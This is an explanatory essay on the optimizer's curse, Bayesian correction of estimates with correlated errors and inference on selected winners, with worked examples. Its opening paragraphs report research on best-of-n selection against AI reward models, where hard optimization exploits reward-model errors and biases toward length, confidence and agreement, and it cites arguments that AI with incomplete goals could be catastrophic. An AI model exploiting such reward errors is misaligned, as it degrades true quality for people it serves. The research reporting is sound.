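Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the errors are related to true value, and it can do so even when the tails are light. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies questions with right and wrong answers. If scores are normal and vary much more among wrong answers than among correct ones, best-of-n selection can get worse as n grows. For example, half of all answers might be correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2.

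| Answers with scores above | Share of all answers | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 62% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 6% |

The reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 67% of the time. Best-of-2 selection returns a correct answer 59% of the time, but best-of-300 selection almost always returns a wrong one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. If a reward model ranks most pairs of typical answers correctly, best-of-n selection with a well-chosen n is as good as any method at producing answers that beat ordinary ones. If n is too large, it can still select poor answers that score well.

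Researchers who consider such errors dangerous often point to incomplete goals. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes as a formal argument that an AI system with an incomplete goal could be catastrophic. This doesn't contradict the relaxed view in *Embedded Agency*, which concerns ordinary noise in a proxy. The practical disagreement is over whether the errors of real reward models resemble such noise. The measured biases toward length, confidence and agreement suggest that these errors often don't. A Bayesian correction can still work in principle, but it requires knowing how the errors are related to true value.

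Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view from indirect evidence. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. Yet Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that optimizing too hard against a reward model lowers true quality. Light-tailed independent errors can't produce that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. They acknowledge that Gao's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors. Heavy tails alone could make quality fall from a peak, but not below that of the original model.

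They also suggest that future reward models should aim for errors that are unrelated to what people value. High-scoring answers would still be overrated, but they would be no worse than the rest.

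## Correcting estimates whose errors are correlated

A decision maker who can't get better estimates may still be able to correct the ones she has. Smith and Winkler recommend treating them as evidence about the true values instead of taking them at face value.

She starts with a prior, a probability distribution she assigns to the options' true values before anyone analyses them. She also specifies how large the estimation errors tend to be and how they are correlated. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine these with the estimates, which gives a new distribution for the true values. The average value of option i under this distribution is its posterior mean, v̂_i, and she picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

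A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the remedy, objects that this only produces a new batch of estimates, so the same problem should return. It doesn't, because a raw estimate is right on average given the true values, while a posterior mean is right on average given the estimates:

average of (v̂_i − μ_i), given all the estimates = 0

The decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values when she chooses. If the prior and the description of the errors are right, the posterior mean of whichever option she picks equals that option's true value on average, even when the errors are correlated.

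### Gaps and levels

If the true values and errors are normal and unrelated to each other, the posterior means are

posterior mean = m + Σ_μ(Σ_μ + Σ_ε)⁻¹(V − m)

V is the list of estimates and m is the list of prior means. Σ_μ and Σ_ε are the covariance matrices of the true values and the errors, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. With a single option, the posterior mean is the prior mean plus a fraction σ_μ²/(σ_μ² + σ_ε²) of the difference between the estimate and the prior mean. With several options, each posterior mean can depend on all the estimates.

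Take ten options with a prior mean of zero. Their true values are independent with a variance of 1, and their errors also have a variance of 1 but a correlation of 0.75. Only the private part of the errors, with a variance of 0.25, affects the gaps between options. The average of the ten true values has a variance of 0.1, and the average of the ten errors has a variance of (1 + 9 × 0.75)/10 = 0.775. So

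share of each gap to keep = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80

share of the average level to keep = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.775) = 0.11

An analyst who assumes independent errors would apply 0.50 to both. The next table gives the right shares for different correlations, and the expected disappointment before and after a correction that assumes everything is independent.

| Correlation of 0.75 among | Share of gaps to keep | Share of average level to keep | Disappointment, raw estimates | Disappointment, after assuming independence |
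|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.00 |
| Errors only | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| True values only | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.38 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

When only the errors are correlated, the correction overshoots. The winner turns out 0.52 better than its corrected estimate, a larger miss than the 0.34 without correction. When the true values and errors are equally correlated, the two mistakes cancel.

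All these corrections leave the ranking of the ten options unchanged, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to choose any option at all. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, the ten estimates average −2, and the best is −0.5. An analyst who assumes independence halves the best estimate to −0.25 and recommends doing nothing. An analyst who uses the full model gets 0.114 × (−2) + 0.80 × 1.5 = 0.97 and recommends the option. Under the full model, the low average is mostly due to the shared error, and the option's lead of 1.5 over that average is mostly due to real value.

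### When ignoring the correlation changes the choice

Correcting the estimates can change their ranking when the errors depend on a feature of the options. Suppose the true values of two options have independent standard normal priors, and the estimation error for option i is b·x_i plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, where x_i is the option's feature. The decision maker doesn't know b and gives it a standard normal prior. The features are x = (1, 2) and the estimates are V = (1, 2.2).

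The second option has the higher raw estimate, but its error variance is also much larger, 4.25 compared with 1.25. An analyst who shrinks each estimate separately gets 1/2.25 = 0.44 for the first option and 2.2/5.25 = 0.42 for the second, and so picks the first.

The full model uses the covariance of the two errors, which is 2:

Σ_μ + Σ_ε = [2.25, 2; 2, 5.25]

posterior means = (0.11, 0.38)

The joint correction favors the second option. Estimating b first gives the same result. Together, the two estimates suggest that b is about 0.86, so the bias is probably about 0.86 in the first estimate and 1.73 in the second. Subtracting these biases leaves 0.14 and 0.47, and multiplying by 0.80, the usual shrinkage factor for the private noise, gives 0.11 and 0.38. The separate corrections don't get this result because they don't use the first estimate as evidence about the error in the second.

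Ignoring the correlation isn't always harmful. The table compares the three rules over many decisions of this kind. On average, a random pick would be worth 0 and a pick made with perfect knowledge would be worth 0.56.

| Rule | If the first estimate is 1, the second option wins above | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimate | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Separate shrinkage, ignoring correlation | 2.33 | 0.47 |
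| Full model | 1.71 | 0.48 |

Shrinking each estimate separately discounts the second option too much, but it still works better than using the raw estimates, which discount it too little. Separate shrinkage leads to a different choice than the full model in about 9% of decisions, compared with about 16% for the raw ranking.

### What the estimates cannot reveal

The full model assumed that the feature has nothing to do with true value. Suppose instead that each unit of the feature is really worth c, so that μ_i = c·x_i + u_i, where u_i is the rest of the option's value. Then

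V_i = (b + c)·x_i + u_i + e_i

The estimates depend only on the sum b + c. If they rise by 2 for every unit of x, the analysts may be overrating each unit by 2, each unit may really be worth 2, or the truth may be in between.

In the two-option example, suppose the decision maker believed that b was zero and c was a standard normal draw. She would expect the same distribution of estimates as before. But from the estimates (1, 2.2) she would conclude that the options are worth 0.97 and 2.11, instead of 0.11 and 0.38. She could never learn which belief was right by collecting more estimates of the same kind.

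A company can use outcomes to separate b from c. If it records the outcomes of options picked at random and plots each estimate's error against x, the slope is b. Using only the winners' outcomes gives a misleading slope. For example, if each decision has ten options, b is 1, and true values, features and private errors all have a standard deviation of 1, the slope among the winners is 0.72. Winners with little of the feature usually needed a lucky private error to win, so their estimates are too high as well, which flattens the slope.

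An analyst who has only the winners' records can avoid this by predicting the outcome from the estimate and the feature together. In the same example the result would be

predicted outcome = 0.5 × V − 0.5 × x

which is exactly the posterior mean. Selection doesn't distort this regression, because whether an option wins depends on its own estimate, which the regression already includes, and on the other options' estimates, which are unrelated to it here. If the options in one decision share an error, the other estimates contain information too, and the regression has to include them.

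A faster method is to vary the feature while holding true value fixed. A car buyer could ask the same appraiser to value a car before and after a new coat of paint. Any increase in the appraisal beyond what the paint is worth is an estimate of b. The tests of reward models with rewritten answers used this method.

We can use the model to calculate how much such a test would improve the choice. Given the two estimates above, b has a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The first option becomes the better choice if b is above 1.2, which has a probability of about 23%. A test that revealed b exactly would therefore raise the expected true value of the choice from 0.38 to about 0.43.

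### Making errors shared on purpose

Analysts can also plan a comparison so that more of the error cancels. They can have the same judges score all the options, set the same test questions for every candidate, or simulate competing designs with common random numbers. For example, someone comparing two checkout layouts for a supermarket can send the same simulated customers through both. If each of N conditions applies to both options, then

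variance of the average gap = s² / N

where s is the difference noise. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.75, this variance is a quarter of what it would be for unrelated conditions, so the analyst needs only a quarter as many simulation runs.

The gain can be much larger. Box, Hunter and Hunter's textbook *Statistics for Experimenters* (1978) describes an experiment in which ten boys each wore one sole material on one foot and a different material on the other. The second material wore down by 0.41 units more on average. Some boys wear out their shoes much faster than others, so treating the results as two unrelated groups gives the difference a standard error of 1.11. Comparing each boy's two shoes reduces it to 0.12. An experiment with separate groups would need about 80 times as many boys to reach the same standard error.

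Testing options under the same conditions makes the comparison noisier if they respond to those conditions in opposite ways. An umbrella stall and an ice cream stall do well in different weather, so testing both on the same few days gives a noisier estimate of the difference between them than testing them on unrelated days.

Pairing also doesn't remove a bias toward a feature. Suppose judges score essays, and their leniency toward a four-page essay has a standard deviation of 10 points. Some judges favour long essays and others short ones, and this preference has a standard deviation of 3 points per page. Private noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in the gap between two essays.

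| Length of the two essays | A different judge for each essay | The same judge for both |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 pages | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| 2 and 6 pages | 17.9 | 13.9 |

Using the same judge removes the leniency error in both rows. But when the lengths differ, the variance due to taste doubles, because a judge who overrates the long essay also underrates the short one. Adding judges helps only if their tastes differ.

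### Correcting the winner without a prior

Statisticians have also developed corrections that need no prior, and these usually start from confidence intervals. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the usual interval contains it less often when the option was picked for its high estimate. Among ten equally good options with independent normal errors, the interval for the option with the highest estimate contains its true value only 78% of the time.

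*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and intervals that allow for this selection. The working paper, first posted in 2018, sets out the method for normal errors with a known covariance matrix and any true values. Suppose option 1 wins with an estimate of 2, the runner-up's estimate is 1, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Given the runner-up's estimate, option 1 could have won only with an estimate above 1. The corrected estimate is 1.69, the true value at which half of option 1's estimates above 1 would also be above 2. Whatever the true values are, the method's corrected estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low.

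If the errors are correlated, a higher estimate for option 1 would usually have come with a higher estimate for the runner-up. The method therefore holds fixed only V₂ − ρV₁, the part of the runner-up's estimate that is unrelated to option 1's. When the standard deviations are equal, option 1 wins if its estimate is above

cutoff = (V₂ − ρV₁) / (1 − ρ)

The table gives the corrected value of a winning estimate of 2. At a correlation of 0.75, the cutoff is −2 instead of 1, so an estimate of 2 is far enough above it that selection hardly matters.

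| Error correlation ρ | Runner-up's estimate is 1.0 | Runner-up's estimate is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | −4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | −1.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.55 |

The last column shows a weakness of the method. When the top estimates are close, the winner's estimate is only just above the cutoff. Winning so narrowly is most typical of an option with a very low true value, so the correction can be enormous. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple rule for the conditional test. An option's p-value is the chance of an estimate at least as high as the one observed if the option's true value were zero. At the 10% level, the winner's p-value must be below a tenth of the next smallest. With independent estimates of 2 and 1, the p-values are 0.023 and 0.159, so the winner fails this test, even though 0.023 would be convincing for an option chosen in advance.

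An alternative is to use projection intervals, which are wide enough to cover all the options at once. For ten independent errors of standard deviation 1, each interval must extend 2.80 either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. If all ten errors were identical, 1.96 would be enough. Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid that limits the length of the conditional interval. In their simulations, the hybrid was typically shorter than either.

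They applied the corrections to an experiment on matching donations to a charity. The corrected estimates for the best-performing treatment were below its conventional confidence interval. They also studied neighbourhoods selected by estimated economic mobility in the 50 largest US commuting zones. The corrections lowered the estimates and widened the intervals, but the corrected results still strongly indicated that moving to the selected neighbourhoods would bring gains.

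Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, handle near-ties between the highest estimates by adding a little randomness to the selection. Each option's chance of being selected is proportional to e^(V_i/t), where V_i is its estimated value and a smaller t makes the option with the highest estimate more likely to be selected. The user sets t by choosing how much estimated value she is willing to give up. In an example with normally distributed data, this method selected options almost as good as those with the highest estimates, and the conditional method without randomness gave intervals about six times as long. Splitting the data gave intervals about as long as the randomized method's but selected much worse options.

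When the options form a continuous range, such as all possible portfolios of 40 assets, neighbouring options share most of their errors and there is no obvious runner-up. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, instead calculate the bias from how strongly each observation influences the chosen decision. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, evaluating portfolios on the same data used to choose them overstated their performance. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the portfolio to four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, understated it, while the calculated correction gave an estimate close to the true value.

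The methods for winners evaluate a choice, and Andrews and colleagues stress that theirs isn't meant to improve it. The methods also assume that the estimates have no bias beyond the errors that the covariance matrix describes. Analysts can include b in that matrix if it is a random draw with a known variance, but if it is a fixed bias that nobody has noticed, the corrected interval will be in the wrong place.

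### Matching the correction to the purpose

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments to compare corrections on three targets: disappointment, regret, and how far the winning estimate exceeds the best option's true value. The table gives the best method for each target, with the true difference between the treatments measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

| True difference | Least biased for the winner's own value | Least biased for the best treatment's value | Lowest regret |
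|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw estimates |
| 0.8 | Raw estimates | Raw estimates | Raw estimates |

Cross-fitting picks the option with the highest estimate in one half of the data and estimates its value with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the data, measures how far their highest estimates exceed the original highest estimate on average, and subtracts that amount from the original.

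Choosing by the raw estimates gives the lowest regret because it uses all the data. With 100 people and a true difference of 0.2, choosing with all the data selects the worse treatment 16% of the time, and using only half the data raises this to 24%. A company can avoid this loss by choosing with all the data and using a correction only to forecast the result.

The simulations assume that each treatment has its own group of people, which makes the sampling errors independent, so they don't show how the methods would rank if the estimates shared errors. When the errors differ in size or vary with a feature of the options, as in the two-option example above, raw estimates no longer give the lowest regret, because using the full model leads to better choices.

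### The objection that the inputs are guesses

A Bayesian correction requires the spread of the true values, the size of the errors and all the correlations, and often nobody knows them. titotal considers these quantities hard to estimate for charities. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* worries that the correction could at worst mask old mistakes. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the guarantee of zero expected disappointment fails if the decision maker's prior differs from the real distribution of true values. In the ten-option example, a wrong guess about the error correlation was enough to make the corrected forecast worse than the raw one.

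A decision maker who declines to guess a prior or the correlations between errors still relies on assumptions about them. Taking estimates at face value gives the same answer as using a prior so wide that every true value is equally plausible, which would make a charity that saves a million lives per dollar as likely as one that saves none. Leaving out the correlations means assuming they are zero.

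Analysts can also estimate some of the inputs from data. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which treats the average and spread of the true values as unknowns too. Berman and colleagues use a simpler version, called empirical Bayes. They subtract the error variance from the variance of the estimates across options and attribute the remainder to differences among the true values.

This can go badly wrong if the errors are correlated. In the example with ten options and an error correlation of 0.75, the estimates have a variance of 1.25 around their average. An analyst who subtracts the full error variance of 1 concludes that the real differences have a variance of only 0.25, and keeps 20% of each gap instead of 80%. Subtracting only the private variance of 0.25 would give the right answer, but that requires knowing the correlation, which the estimates alone don't reveal.

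How well a correction works also depends on the shape of the prior. In the neighbourhood data, Andrews and colleagues found that the usual empirical Bayes correction reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, because it assumes a normal prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor to make the result less sensitive to the prior.

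A decision maker can also check whether different guesses would change the choice. In the two-option example, the least certain input is the standard deviation of b, so the table shows the calculation for several values of it.

| Standard deviation of b | Posterior mean, first option | Posterior mean, second option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
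| No limit | −0.06 | 0.03 |

The second option is ahead in every row, so the decision maker can choose it without settling the question. But her forecast of its value depends almost entirely on her guess, so she would need to find out more about b before deciding whether to pay 0.5 for it. The choice between the two options is more sensitive to the average of b. With a standard deviation of 1, the first option would be ahead if she expected b to average more than 1.68 instead of zero.

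After enough decisions, outcomes can show whether the guesses were right. If the model is correct, the posterior means of the chosen options match their true values on average. Records of winners give a misleading measure of the bias in raw estimates, but they are a fair test of posterior means, which already allow for selection. In the ten-option example, an analyst who wrongly assumed independent errors would see the winners beat their forecasts by 0.52 on average. If outcomes revealed true values exactly, the average over 20 separate decisions would have a standard error of about 0.15, so the mistake would be fairly obvious. Detecting it would take more decisions if luck also affected the outcomes. If all 20 decisions used the same wrong forecast of sales or prices, they would provide little more evidence about that forecast's error than a single decision.
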